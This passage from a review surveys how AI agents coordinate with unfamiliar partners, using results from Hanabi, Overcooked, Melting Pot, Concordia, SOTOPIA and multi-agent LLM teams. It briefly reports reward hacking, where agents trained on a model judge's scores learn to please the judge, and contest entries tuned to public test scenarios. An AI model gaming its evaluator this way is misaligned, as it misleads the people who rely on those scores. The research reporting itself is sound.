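$$J_{\text{OP}}(A) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi_A^1, \phi(\pi_A^2))$$

$\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers with the same reward, and $|\Phi|$ is its size. If an agent always pulls the third lever, its copy will now usually pull a different one. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours, so a code that gave "blue" a special meaning no longer worked. They also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicted whether each of its own cards was playable.

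| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play clearly helped, but the prediction task alone helped slightly more, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on what a hint reveals. Other-play removes only the codes that the shuffling breaks. One agent, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. The designer also has to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged, though *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a broader set of equivalences.

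Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board-game club play with both an other-play agent and a self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Across 20 shuffled decks, the other-play agent did better on 15, worse on three and equally well on two. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. A good cross-play score with such similar agents therefore did not guarantee that it could play well with people.

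People also find it difficult to cooperate with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hanabi experts with over 500 hours of practice and two AI agents played anonymously with a range of people. Both agents scored higher than the experts overall. The experts scored clearly higher than the agents when their partners were also experts, although these groups were small.

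### Standard partners and newer language models

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial partners that play like humans, to avoid the cost of testing with people. They first trained networks to imitate 101,096 two-player games from an online Hanabi site. Because these networks played poorly in unfamiliar positions, the team improved them by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from human play. In games they had not trained on, the finished two-player partners chose the human player's move 63% of the time. The team keeps the partners on a server and allows each entrant 1,000 games, so that nobody can train against them. The team had not yet compared the partners with live human players.

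Off-belief learning, the best initial entry in the two-player game, scored 21.04 without using any human games. It trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference strategy had chosen them, which makes it harder for a pair to develop a private code. Other-play scored 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16. The language model DeepSeek-R1, choosing each move from a text description, scored 5.43. Giving it a description of the H-group conventions, the hint meanings that players on the site agree on, raised its score to 9.91. Its median was zero in both cases, so it lost all its lives in at least half of its games. It played only 100 games. In the three-player version, DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, 14.62, but off-belief learning was not in that comparison.

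Language models have since done much better in a different role, writing the program that plays the game. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each model the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that would play well with programs written independently. The model could test its program with copies of itself or with practice partners that it wrote, but it never saw the independent programs. Each model did this six times, from differently worded instructions. The language model took no part in the games that followed, so any understanding of partners had to be in the program's code.

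Chirra and colleagues tested the programs with the human-like partners and with a bot that players had written to follow the H-group conventions:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Human-like partners | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
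| The same, told the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Separate runs of the method in the first row cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but they do badly with the human-like partners and worse with the convention bot. Training apparently led every run to the same conventions, which other players don't use. Cross-play within one method can reveal private conventions only if different runs arrive at different ones.

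Claude Fable 5.1's programs played Hanabi less well with each other but adapted far better to outsiders. A written description of the conventions raised their score with the convention bot by more than five points. It made no clear difference with the human-like partners, perhaps because it covered only the first level of conventions and people also use many others. The hybrid is a neural network that trained by self-play while a program written by GPT-6 Astra biased it towards particular moves. The hybrid combined the skill of the older methods with conventions that other players could follow.

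### Unfamiliar kitchens

In Overcooked, two cooks in a small grid-world kitchen fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver dishes for a shared reward. Carroll and colleagues introduced it as a test in 2019. They found that agents trained by self-play did well with each other but poorly with people, and that training with a model of human play helped. Researchers took the poor results with people as evidence that the self-play agents had trouble coordinating with new partners.

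Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that much of the trouble had a simpler cause: new partners created situations that the agents had never encountered in self-play. When a person left plates on several counters, for example, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they had learned every step needed to make the soup.

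In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights. Bob can always name the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so he and Alice don't need to agree on which button to use. Agents trained by self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

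To test this explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues paired separately trained agents, recorded the situations that came up, and used them as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with its own copy, so it couldn't agree on anything with the others. The average scores in the five original kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Self-play / cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play / cross-play, varied starting points |
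|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Two kitchens had no real gap to begin with, so a high cross-play score there isn't evidence of adapting to a partner. In Forced Coordination, the varied starting points removed almost the whole gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the difficulty in Overcooked, but this is slightly too strong for the other two kitchens. One of them, Coordination Ring, still had a gap of 71 points, down from 118. The remaining gap may come partly from situations that the training still missed and partly from real disagreements about who does what.

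Switching to an unfamiliar partner changes both how the partner responds and which situations the agent encounters. An experimenter can separate these effects by pairing the agent with a copy of itself and starting them in a kitchen as an unfamiliar partner would have left it. If the agent still fails, the situation alone is enough to cause the failure.

OvercookedV2 adds information that only one cook has. The kitchen has several possible recipes, each cook sees only nearby tiles, and in some layouts delivering a wrong dish loses points. In one group of layouts, the cook who knows the recipe can give up points to press a button that shows it to the other. Another group has no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a signal as they go. Gessler and colleagues tested the older methods on one small layout of each kind, and Chirra and colleagues later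 tested programs written by language models on the same layouts.

| Method | Paid button: self-play / cross-play | Feedback only: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| Varied starting points | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| Training with a varied group of partners | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
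| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

Varied starting points no longer solve the problem, which suggests that these layouts test coordination more directly. In 2025, Gessler and colleagues thought that fundamentally new methods were needed. A year later, general-purpose language models wrote programs whose scores barely dropped when they were paired with an unfamiliar program. But in a larger feedback-only layout, the scores of Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 to 120. Weaker models also wrote less compatible programs, and Chirra and colleagues cite an earlier 2026 study in which older models, such as GPT-5.2, did badly even on simple coordination tasks.

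The models' training data could have included descriptions of these kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts or describe what made them difficult, while Claude Fable 5.1 named all six but could not reproduce any of them exactly. The programs also worked well together in two newly designed kitchens. Their success is therefore unlikely to come from memorized solutions, though general knowledge of Overcooked may well have helped.

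### Melting Pot: strangers with their own goals

Players in Hanabi and Overcooked share one reward, but the Melting Pot tests include mixed motives, where players can gain by cooperating but may also gain at each other's expense. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) separates the physical world, called the substrate, from the agents in it. The agents under test, called the focal population, train in the substrate without meeting the background population, which the experimenters trained separately. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular mixture of the two populations. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode, where they have to cope with a few outsiders, and the minority in visitor mode, where they have to fit in.

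Two cooking scenarios in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) use the same kitchen, but the best behaviour for the focal agent depends on the background population. In one, the focal agent joins three cooks with an established routine and has to help without getting in their way. In the other, the three cooks each try to do everything themselves, so the focal agent does best by working independently too.

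The 2023 Melting Pot contest, which Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe, used four substrates and 51 held-out scenarios. The score was the average reward of the focal agents alone. Since rewards vary a lot between substrates, the organizers rescaled them:

$$s = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{worst}}$ and $R_{\text{best}}$ are the scores of the worst and best baselines. If these are 10 and 30, an entry that earns 36 gets 1.3. A score above 1 means the entry beat the best baseline, which may not have been very cooperative.

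Eight of the 23 final teams scored above 1. The winning team wrote separate rules by hand for each substrate, including rules for telling focal agents from background agents, and refined the rules by watching how they performed. High-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, and in one recording two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared its territory. These agents responded to who their partners were but used the information to help their own group.

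The held-out scenarios offered limited protection against this kind of tuning. For ten days, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could adjust their entries. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones. They recommend measuring how the background agents fare and ranking teams on each substrate separately, so that a team can't win on a few strong results.

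In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest entries by estimating which abilities each scenario required and how well each entry met those requirements. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no cooperative abilities, and some lower-ranked entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. The contest ranking is therefore a poor guide to which agents cooperated best.

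### Concordia: the same question in words

A successor contest in 2024 tested language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In Concordia, agents say in ordinary language what they want to do, and a game master decides what happens. In three of the contest's five settings, friends who prefer different pubs try to spend the evening together, merchants haggle over fruit, and workers decide whether to join a strike that succeeds only if enough of them take part. The other two settings are an alliance between villages and a reality show built from classic dilemmas.

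All contestants used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote the code around it, such as its memory and the questions it was prompted with before acting. Differences between entries therefore came from that code. Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organizers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with new circumstances and partners.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible. Only five of the 25 entries were clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several contestants reported that their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests that these contestants had tuned their agents too closely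 to the public scenarios.

In the final round, the top five entries and the baseline played each other. The entry that had ranked first finished last, below the baseline, and the one that had ranked fourth won. The exact order means little because the rating system is sensitive to chance when agents are close in ability. But a good score with the organizers' partners didn't guarantee a good score with other contestants' agents.

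Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards and sometimes produced no usable answer, so the contest is weak evidence about what language models can do now. The 2026 results of Chirra and colleagues are far better. In Yokai, a cooperative memory game, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reached cross-play scores of 6.9 and 6.5 in a version where people had averaged 5.7 over 25 games. But all the players in these games want the same thing, so the games don't test whether an agent can persuade a reluctant worker to strike or turn down an unfair price.

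### Doing well without a model of the partner

These scores may not measure social cognition. An agent might do well with unfamiliar partners because it is good at the game or generally helpful, without representing anything about them.

Several results support the sceptic. The Bob who trained with random button presses succeeds with every Alice without needing to know anything about her. An other-play agent pulls the 0.9 lever whoever its partner is. In Hanabi, the hybrid scored 21.97 with the convention bot, while the bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. The copy already follows the bot's conventions exactly, so the hybrid's advantage most likely comes from playing better Hanabi.

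However, skill alone is not enough. The self-play agents in the first row of the Hanabi results were excellent players but scored 4.41 with the same bot. Chirra and colleagues also asked models to write programs that would do as well as possible with their own copies. More capable models scored higher in self-play, but their scores also dropped more when their programs were paired with each other. Greater ability made the private codes more effective, but improved cooperation with strangers only when the instructions asked for it.

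A cooperative disposition also has limits. It would help in many Concordia scenarios, since the organizers designed most of them to reward cooperation. But they also included some uncooperative partners, who can exploit an agent that always gives way. An entry named FairAltruisticV2 finished 21st of 26, so if the name is accurate, being fair and altruistic did not guarantee a high rank.

Shared background knowledge is harder to rule out. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them may independently choose the same obvious signal, such as putting an onion on the counter to ask for onion soup. People also rely on common knowledge this way, and it helps them cooperate. But two agents can get a high cross-play score this way without either learning anything about the other during the game.

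The example with the red and green lights suggests a stricter test. A Bob with a fixed rule succeeds with one team's Alice and fails with the other's, so he averages 50% across the two. If Bob learns after each round where the apple was, he can guess once and then follow whichever code his partner uses. Over $T$ rounds his expected success rate is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + (T-1)}{T} = 1 - \frac{1}{2T}$$

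which is 95% for ten rounds. The feedback-only kitchens in OvercookedV2 allow this kind of learning, but an agent doesn't need it if its partner happens to start with the same signal. An experimenter could remove that possibility with a scripted partner that uses the obvious signals in reverse.

Chirra and colleagues report that some of the programs predict their partner's responses, detect when a partner departs from an established signal, and switch to a new one. They used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the code, so a direct test would be useful. Because the programs are readable, an experimenter could delete the part that tracks the partner and measure how far the score falls when the signals are reversed. A large fall would show that the program needs information about its partner to do well, which is what functional theory of mind requires. It would not show that the program represents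 what the partner believes, since Bob could pass the two-light test by remembering which box went with which colour.

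## Believable and successful conversation

Hanabi and Overcooked have rules that determine the score, but ordinary conversation does not, so testers have to decide what counts as doing well. They may ask whether people find a speaker's behaviour believable, whether the speaker achieves its goal, or whether it uses information that only its partner could give it. A speaker can meet the first two criteria without meeting the third. For example, a salesperson who recites a memorized pitch may be believable and make the sale without listening to the customer.

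### Believable agents in a small town

Believability was the aim of the simulated town that Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) described in *Generative Agents*. Twenty-five characters, all run by GPT-3.5, lived there for two simulated days, each starting from a one-paragraph description. Their full histories were too long for a prompt, so the harness kept a "memory stream" for each character, a list of everything the character had done or noticed. Before the model made a decision, the harness gave each memory a score:

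$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Each memory's score combines recency, importance and relevance, each measured from 0 to 1. Recency falls with the time since the harness last retrieved the memory, importance comes from the model's rating of the event, and relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The harness puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt.

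Two or three times a day, the model also drew general conclusions from recent memories, for example that a character named Klaus was dedicated to his research. Park and colleagues call this reflection. The model planned a character's day by outlining it and then dividing it into actions of 5 to 15 minutes, which it could change when something happened. The harness stored reflections and plans in the memory stream too, so they influenced later decisions.

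The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and another, Maria, a crush on Klaus. By the end, twelve other characters had heard about the party, and five came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The researchers searched the memory streams and confirmed that every character who claimed to know about the party had heard about it in a conversation. Since only Isabella's memory contained the party at first, this is good evidence that characters passed the news to each other.

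The main evaluation measured something else. A hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life and then ranked five sets of answers to interview questions, such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" Some answers came from versions of the agent with parts of its memory removed, which researchers call an ablation study. In the resulting ratings, a higher number means that people more often ranked the answers as more believable:

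| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers playing the character | 22.95 |
| No memories, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

The agent's lead over the human answers is less impressive because the crowdworkers who wrote them were not skilled writers, and Park and colleagues intended their answers only as a basic standard. The ablations show that each kind of memory made the agent's answers more believable. But the raters judged interviews rather than conversations between characters. An agent could do well in an interview by remembering its own life and staying in character, even if it ignored most of what other characters said.

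Isabella, one of Park and colleagues' agents, rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and later said that she was very interested in literature. Friends could believably influence her in this way, but if she would have agreed to anything, we can learn little from her new interest about how she responds to those friends in particular. Park and colleagues suspect that the agents were too cooperative because the model was trained to be helpful. They also compare their agents to animated Disney characters, whose behaviour can be believable without implying "genuine agency".

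Believability nevertheless became the usual standard for such simulations. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of 35 papers, found that 22 relied mainly on subjective judgements such as believability, and 15 of these used nothing else. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate its own believability.

### Private goals and a model judge

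*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a test with 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Two agents play characters who share a situation but have private goals. For example, a buyer wants to pay $80 for a chair and the seller wants $90. How much the characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends can read everything in each other's profiles except secrets, while strangers can read nothing. The agents take turns to speak, gesture or act, for up to 20 turns.

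GPT-4 then scores each speaker on seven dimensions. To check its scores, the researchers had people score 200 of the conversations and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that GPT-4's scores rose and fell exactly in line with people's, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Dimension | Range | Correlation, model speakers | Correlation, human speakers |
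|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship with the partner | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | – |

The judge was reasonably good at recognizing whether a speaker had achieved its goal, but much worse at recognizing whether a speaker had learned anything new and important, the dimension closest to using a partner's information.

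GPT-4 was also the best speaker, with an average goal score of 7.62 across its partners, compared with 6.45 for GPT-3.5 and 5.38 for Llama 2 70B. These scores depend partly on the partner. When GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find out whether they had a mutual friend, GPT-4 failed because Llama 2 repeatedly did not answer its questions.

The researchers then chose 20 difficult tasks and had people play them too, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model:

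| Speaker | Partner | Goal | Believability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Human | 4.85 | 9.25 |
| Human | GPT-4 | 5.95 | 9.15 |
| Human | Human | 6.15 | 9.10 |

The judge found GPT-4 just as believable as people but less successful. The researchers picked these tasks because they were hard for GPT-4 in particular, which probably exaggerates the difference in success somewhat. But the conversations suggest a real weakness. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly that, so further bargaining could only raise the price above its target. Human buyers opened at $400. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and tended to repeat what its partner had said before answering, which looks attentive but can be done without using the information.

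### Training agents to please the judge

A model that can score any conversation can also provide a reward for training. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings this way and collected human ratings as a check. One difficulty is that a single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which lines helped. In *Sotopia-RL* (2025), Yu, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and estimate how much each line contributed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for line $t$ is then

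$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where $G$ is the goal score for the conversation and $A_t$ is the line's estimated contribution. In a conversation that scored 9, a line with a contribution of 0.8 earns 7.2. Yu and colleagues calculated similar rewards for other dimensions, such as the relationship, and combined them. Their agent reached a goal score of 8.31 on the full set of tasks and 7.17 on the hard ones. GPT-4's 7.62 from 2023 is not directly comparable, because it is an average over several partner models, some of them weak.

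An agent trained this way may learn how to get high scores from the judge instead of how to deal with people, a problem known as reward hacking. Yu and colleagues report that rewarding several dimensions reduces it. Keeping the judge out of training provides a more independent check. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) uses DeepSeek-v4-pro to score finished conversations but doesn't use those scores as rewards. The agent therefore isn't directly trained to raise this judge's scores, though the judge may still share preferences with whatever model did influence the training.

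An agent's success also depends on its partner. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a model by self-play on SOTOPIA conversations, with the model playing every character. As in Hanabi, a test with held-out partners would be more informative than a higher self-play score. Most SOTOPIA tests end after one conversation, but *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) puts characters through a series of them. Agents with a simple memory became worse at achieving their goals over the series, while people did consistently well.

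### How well models judge social skill

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether model judges are reliable. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues showed people two replies to the same unfinished conversation, written by different models playing the same character, and asked them to choose the better reply or say that both were good or both poor. On 152 examples labelled by experts, individual people chose the experts' answer 84% of the time. Four language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so 43–45% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing among the four answers at random. The models' explanations matched the experts' in 16–25% of cases, while people's explanations did so in 76%.

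In *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models played 22 social games whose rules determine the winner. Judge scores based on SOTOPIA's criteria agreed with the actual result in 92.5% of comparisons between players. But a game's transcript usually makes it fairly clear who is winning, whereas no rule determines which of two replies to an upset friend is better. Model judges are therefore probably much more reliable when judging whether a buyer got the chair for $80 than when judging whether the buyer was tactful. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) points out that model judges can also be swayed by irrelevant features, such as the length of a text or the order in which they read two texts.

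The people in Social Arena also explained their choices. They gave about as much praise as criticism for how well models stayed in character, but their comments on how models understood others and decided what to do were overwhelmingly negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests based on role-play may overestimate social intelligence. However, each model wrote only one reply to a fixed conversation, so the study didn't test how well models adapt to a partner's next move.

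### One writer or two speakers

To measure how much a single writer gains from knowing both speakers' secrets, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, ran SOTOPIA's scenarios in three ways. In the first, a single writer received both characters' goals and wrote the whole conversation at once. In the second, two separate agents each saw only their own goal. In the third, the agents were still separate, but each could also read the other's goal and secrets. The researchers called these agents "mindreaders". They ran 450 conversations for each model in each set-up, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals:

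| Model | Separate agents | Mindreaders | Single writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Zhou, Su and colleagues attribute the gap to information that the separate agents lack. This can be checked using the mindreaders, which see the other side's goal. For Mixtral, seeing the goal closed 0.81 of the 0.91-point gap, so missing information explains most of it. For GPT-3.5, it closed only 0.50 of 1.49 points, so most of that gap must have another cause. The most likely one is that a single writer controls both characters. A buyer who knows the seller's lowest price still has to persuade the seller, but a writer can simply make the seller agree.

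Bargaining fits this explanation. The single writer's characters reached a deal in 94% of conversations, compared with 30% for the separate agents. Differences in the instructions may have contributed. The separate agents were told they could leave if they lost patience or found the conversation uninteresting, while the writer's instructions listed no such reasons. More deals are not necessarily better. If the buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants $90, any deal leaves at least one of them short of their target.

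In another scenario, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. For example, Donovan and Benjamin each know five people, and only Jacob is on both lists. The single writer had Donovan ask about Jacob almost immediately. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation with a single writer and 39% of the way through with separate agents.

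People also found the single writer's conversations substantially more natural, partly because the separate agents talked too much. GPT-4's scores as a judge did not reflect this difference, with GPT-3.5's characters averaging 9.35 for believability in both set-ups. The single writer therefore did better on people's ratings of naturalness and on the judge's goal scores, even though neither character learned anything from the other.

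This also matters for the simulated town in *Generative Agents*. The paper describes a separate prompt for each line of a conversation, based on the speaker's own memories, but Zhou, Su and colleagues found that an early version of the published code had the model write whole conversations at once. If the party was simulated with that version, the invitations still show that characters carried news from one conversation to the next, but they are much weaker evidence of how two characters responded to each other within one.

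### Why the writer's skill doesn't transfer

Zhou, Su and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of the single writer's conversations, then had it play as separate agents again. Its average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and its speech became much shorter and more natural. In bargaining, the share of conversations that ended in a deal rose from 30% to 93%, but the researchers think the model had copied the writer's agreeable style without learning to negotiate. The model barely improved at finding a shared friend.

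The reason is that the writer chose each line $m$ knowing the conversation so far, $h$, and both private goals, $g_A$ and $g_B$, while the trained agent sees only $h$ and its own goal. The best imitation it can learn is an average over everything its partner's goal might be:

$$P(m \mid h, g_A) = \sum_{g_B} P(g_B \mid h, g_A)\, P(m \mid h, g_A, g_B)$$

The writer names the shared friend early because it knows who that is. An agent that imitates the writer without seeing the other list learns to name one of its own friends early. If it has five friends and each is equally likely to be the shared one, its first guess is right only 20% of the time. The trained model guessed this way when playing Donovan, asking about Chris and then Demetrius.

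Donovan could have asked whether any of Benjamin's friends worked at Maxim Integrated, where Jacob works. Jacob was the only person on Benjamin's list who did, so the answer would have identified the shared friend at once. But a writer who already knows who the shared friend is has no reason to include the question. More conversations of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because they would show the agent how people talk when they already know what they need to find out.

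### Newer models and private information

The closest later test to this one is *MT-PingEval* (2026), in which Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues gave two players private information that they had to combine. In one game, each player has a table of people, and they have to find the one person in both, much like the search for a shared friend. The researchers fixed the total amount the players could write and varied the number of turns from 2 to 16. With two turns, one player summarizes its information and the other answers, while more turns let them ask questions and react. Players could always spread the same summary over more turns, so extra turns should never make them do worse.

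The models usually did no better with more turns, and sometimes they did worse. When each player saw one picture and had to answer a question about both, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with sixteen. The same model without step-by-step reasoning improved from 53.2% to 59.3%, so conversation may partly make up for a lack of reasoning. In the game with tables of people, more turns helped, but mostly because they allowed more guesses. In the 16-turn version, a program that proposed a random person on each turn beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

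People solved a similar picture-matching task 86–91% of the time, using about 60 words between them. They spoke aloud and had no limit on turns, so the comparison with the models is rough. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the best ones, so the study is more useful for showing how to test this skill than for showing what current models lack.

### A chair for sale

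A conversation can be fluent and successful without depending on the partner. For example, a seller is asking $100 for a chair that is worth $100 to a buyer, whose private goal is to pay no more than $80. The seller may be moving house tomorrow and willing to take $60, or may have another offer and refuse anything below $90.

The first buyer admires the chair, mentions that a grandmother had one like it, and politely offers $80 whatever the seller says. The second asks whether anyone else is interested, then offers $60 if the seller mentions moving house and $90 if the seller mentions the other offer. The third appears in a conversation where one writer writes both sides, knows the seller's situation, and has the buyer open with the right price.

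| Seller's situation | Fluent buyer | Buyer who asks | Single writer's buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, will take $60 | Pays $80 | Pays $60 | Pays $60 |
| Has another offer, wants $90 | No sale | Pays $90 | Pays $90 |
| Average gain | $10 | $25 | $25 |

All three buyers could be equally believable. They also have the same success rate, since each meets the goal of paying $80 or less in the first situation but not in the second. The average gain shows that the first buyer didn't adapt to the seller, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two.

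To tell them apart, an experimenter can have the seller reply "I'd rather not say" in both situations. The buyer who asks now cannot tell which situation it is in, so its first offer should be the same in both. The single writer's buyer will still open at $60 in one and $90 in the other, which shows that its knowledge did not come from the conversation. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) uses a broader version of this control, in which agents may volunteer information, ask for it, do both, or do neither and sometimes have to guess.

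## Cooperation scripted by prompts and orchestrators

In most teams of language-model agents, the agents communicate because the developer set them up to, not for reasons of their own. A prompt gives each agent its role, and a program decides who hears from whom. Several leading AI companies now offer such teams for programming, according to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that this is not what multi-agent systems researchers have meant by cooperation since the 1980s. Their co-authors include Michael Wooldridge, who helped write the 1995 definition of an agent.

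### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An intelligent agent must be reactive and proactive towards other agents, not only towards its surroundings.
2. Developers train language models singly, to answer users' requests and not to deal with other agents.
3. In a team, prompts or fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) supply the agents' roles, and an orchestrator or a fixed workflow supplies their contact.
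4. The cooperation therefore comes from the design of the team. It is not native to the agents.

La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models are reactive, since they respond to changes in their prompts, and proactive, since they can split a task into steps. But they think the models lack social ability, and they would add it by including cooperation and competition in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. They think fine-tuning alone is not enough.

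The conclusion is about where cooperation comes from, not whether the agents respond to each other. A new employee who checks a colleague's work because the manager said so may still read it closely.

### Inside a software team

ChatDev is a program that simulates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. A simplified team of the same kind might write a noughts-and-crosses game like this:

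| Turn | Agent | What the orchestrator puts in the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product manager | Role, customer's request | Specification |
| 2 | Programmer | Role, specification | Code |
| 3 | Tester | Role, specification, code | List of faults |
| 4 | Programmer | Role, specification, code, list of faults | Revised code |

The orchestrator repeats the last two turns until the tester finds no faults or three rounds have passed. The programmer never sees the customer's request and cannot ask the manager questions. If the specification omits that the game is for two players, the programmer has to guess, even if the same model would have asked given the chance.

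Replacing an agent with fixed text shows how much the team depends on it. If the experimenter saves the manager's specification and reuses it for the same request, nothing changes for the programmer or the tester. The manager writes only once, before anyone else on the team acts, so it responds to the customer but cannot respond to its teammates.

The tester is different because its list of faults should depend on the code. The experimenter can replace the list with "Check the code for mistakes and fix them." If the final game works just as often as it did with the list, the tester contributed no more than a reminder to look again. To test whether the tester responds to the code, the experimenter can send it the unrevised code a second time. If the tester found three faults in the first round but approves the same code in the second, it is following the usual course of a review instead of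 responding to the code.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, tested a similar replacement in debates. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered a question, read each other's answers and answered again, for three rounds in all. In a placebo version, the agents read messages from debates about other questions, cut or repeated to match the length of the real ones. On multiple-choice exam questions that every agent could read in full, the content of the messages made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 56.7% in real debates and 55.0% in placebo debates.

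In the other task, five agents had to choose one of four candidates. All of them saw evidence that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six facts that favoured the right one. The model chose correctly 92.5% of the time when given all the evidence in a single call. Real debates reached the right answer 18.2% of the time and placebo debates 24.8%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

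The agents in the real debates were influenced by their teammates, and the team did worse as a result. When an agent and its four teammates had all named the wrong candidate, the agent dropped that choice only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were about something else. The team shared all of its members' private facts in only 6% of cases, so the agents mostly exchanged agreement. The placebo debates used 48% more text, which makes the comparison less exact. A stronger model might well share its evidence better.

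### Three surveys of the field

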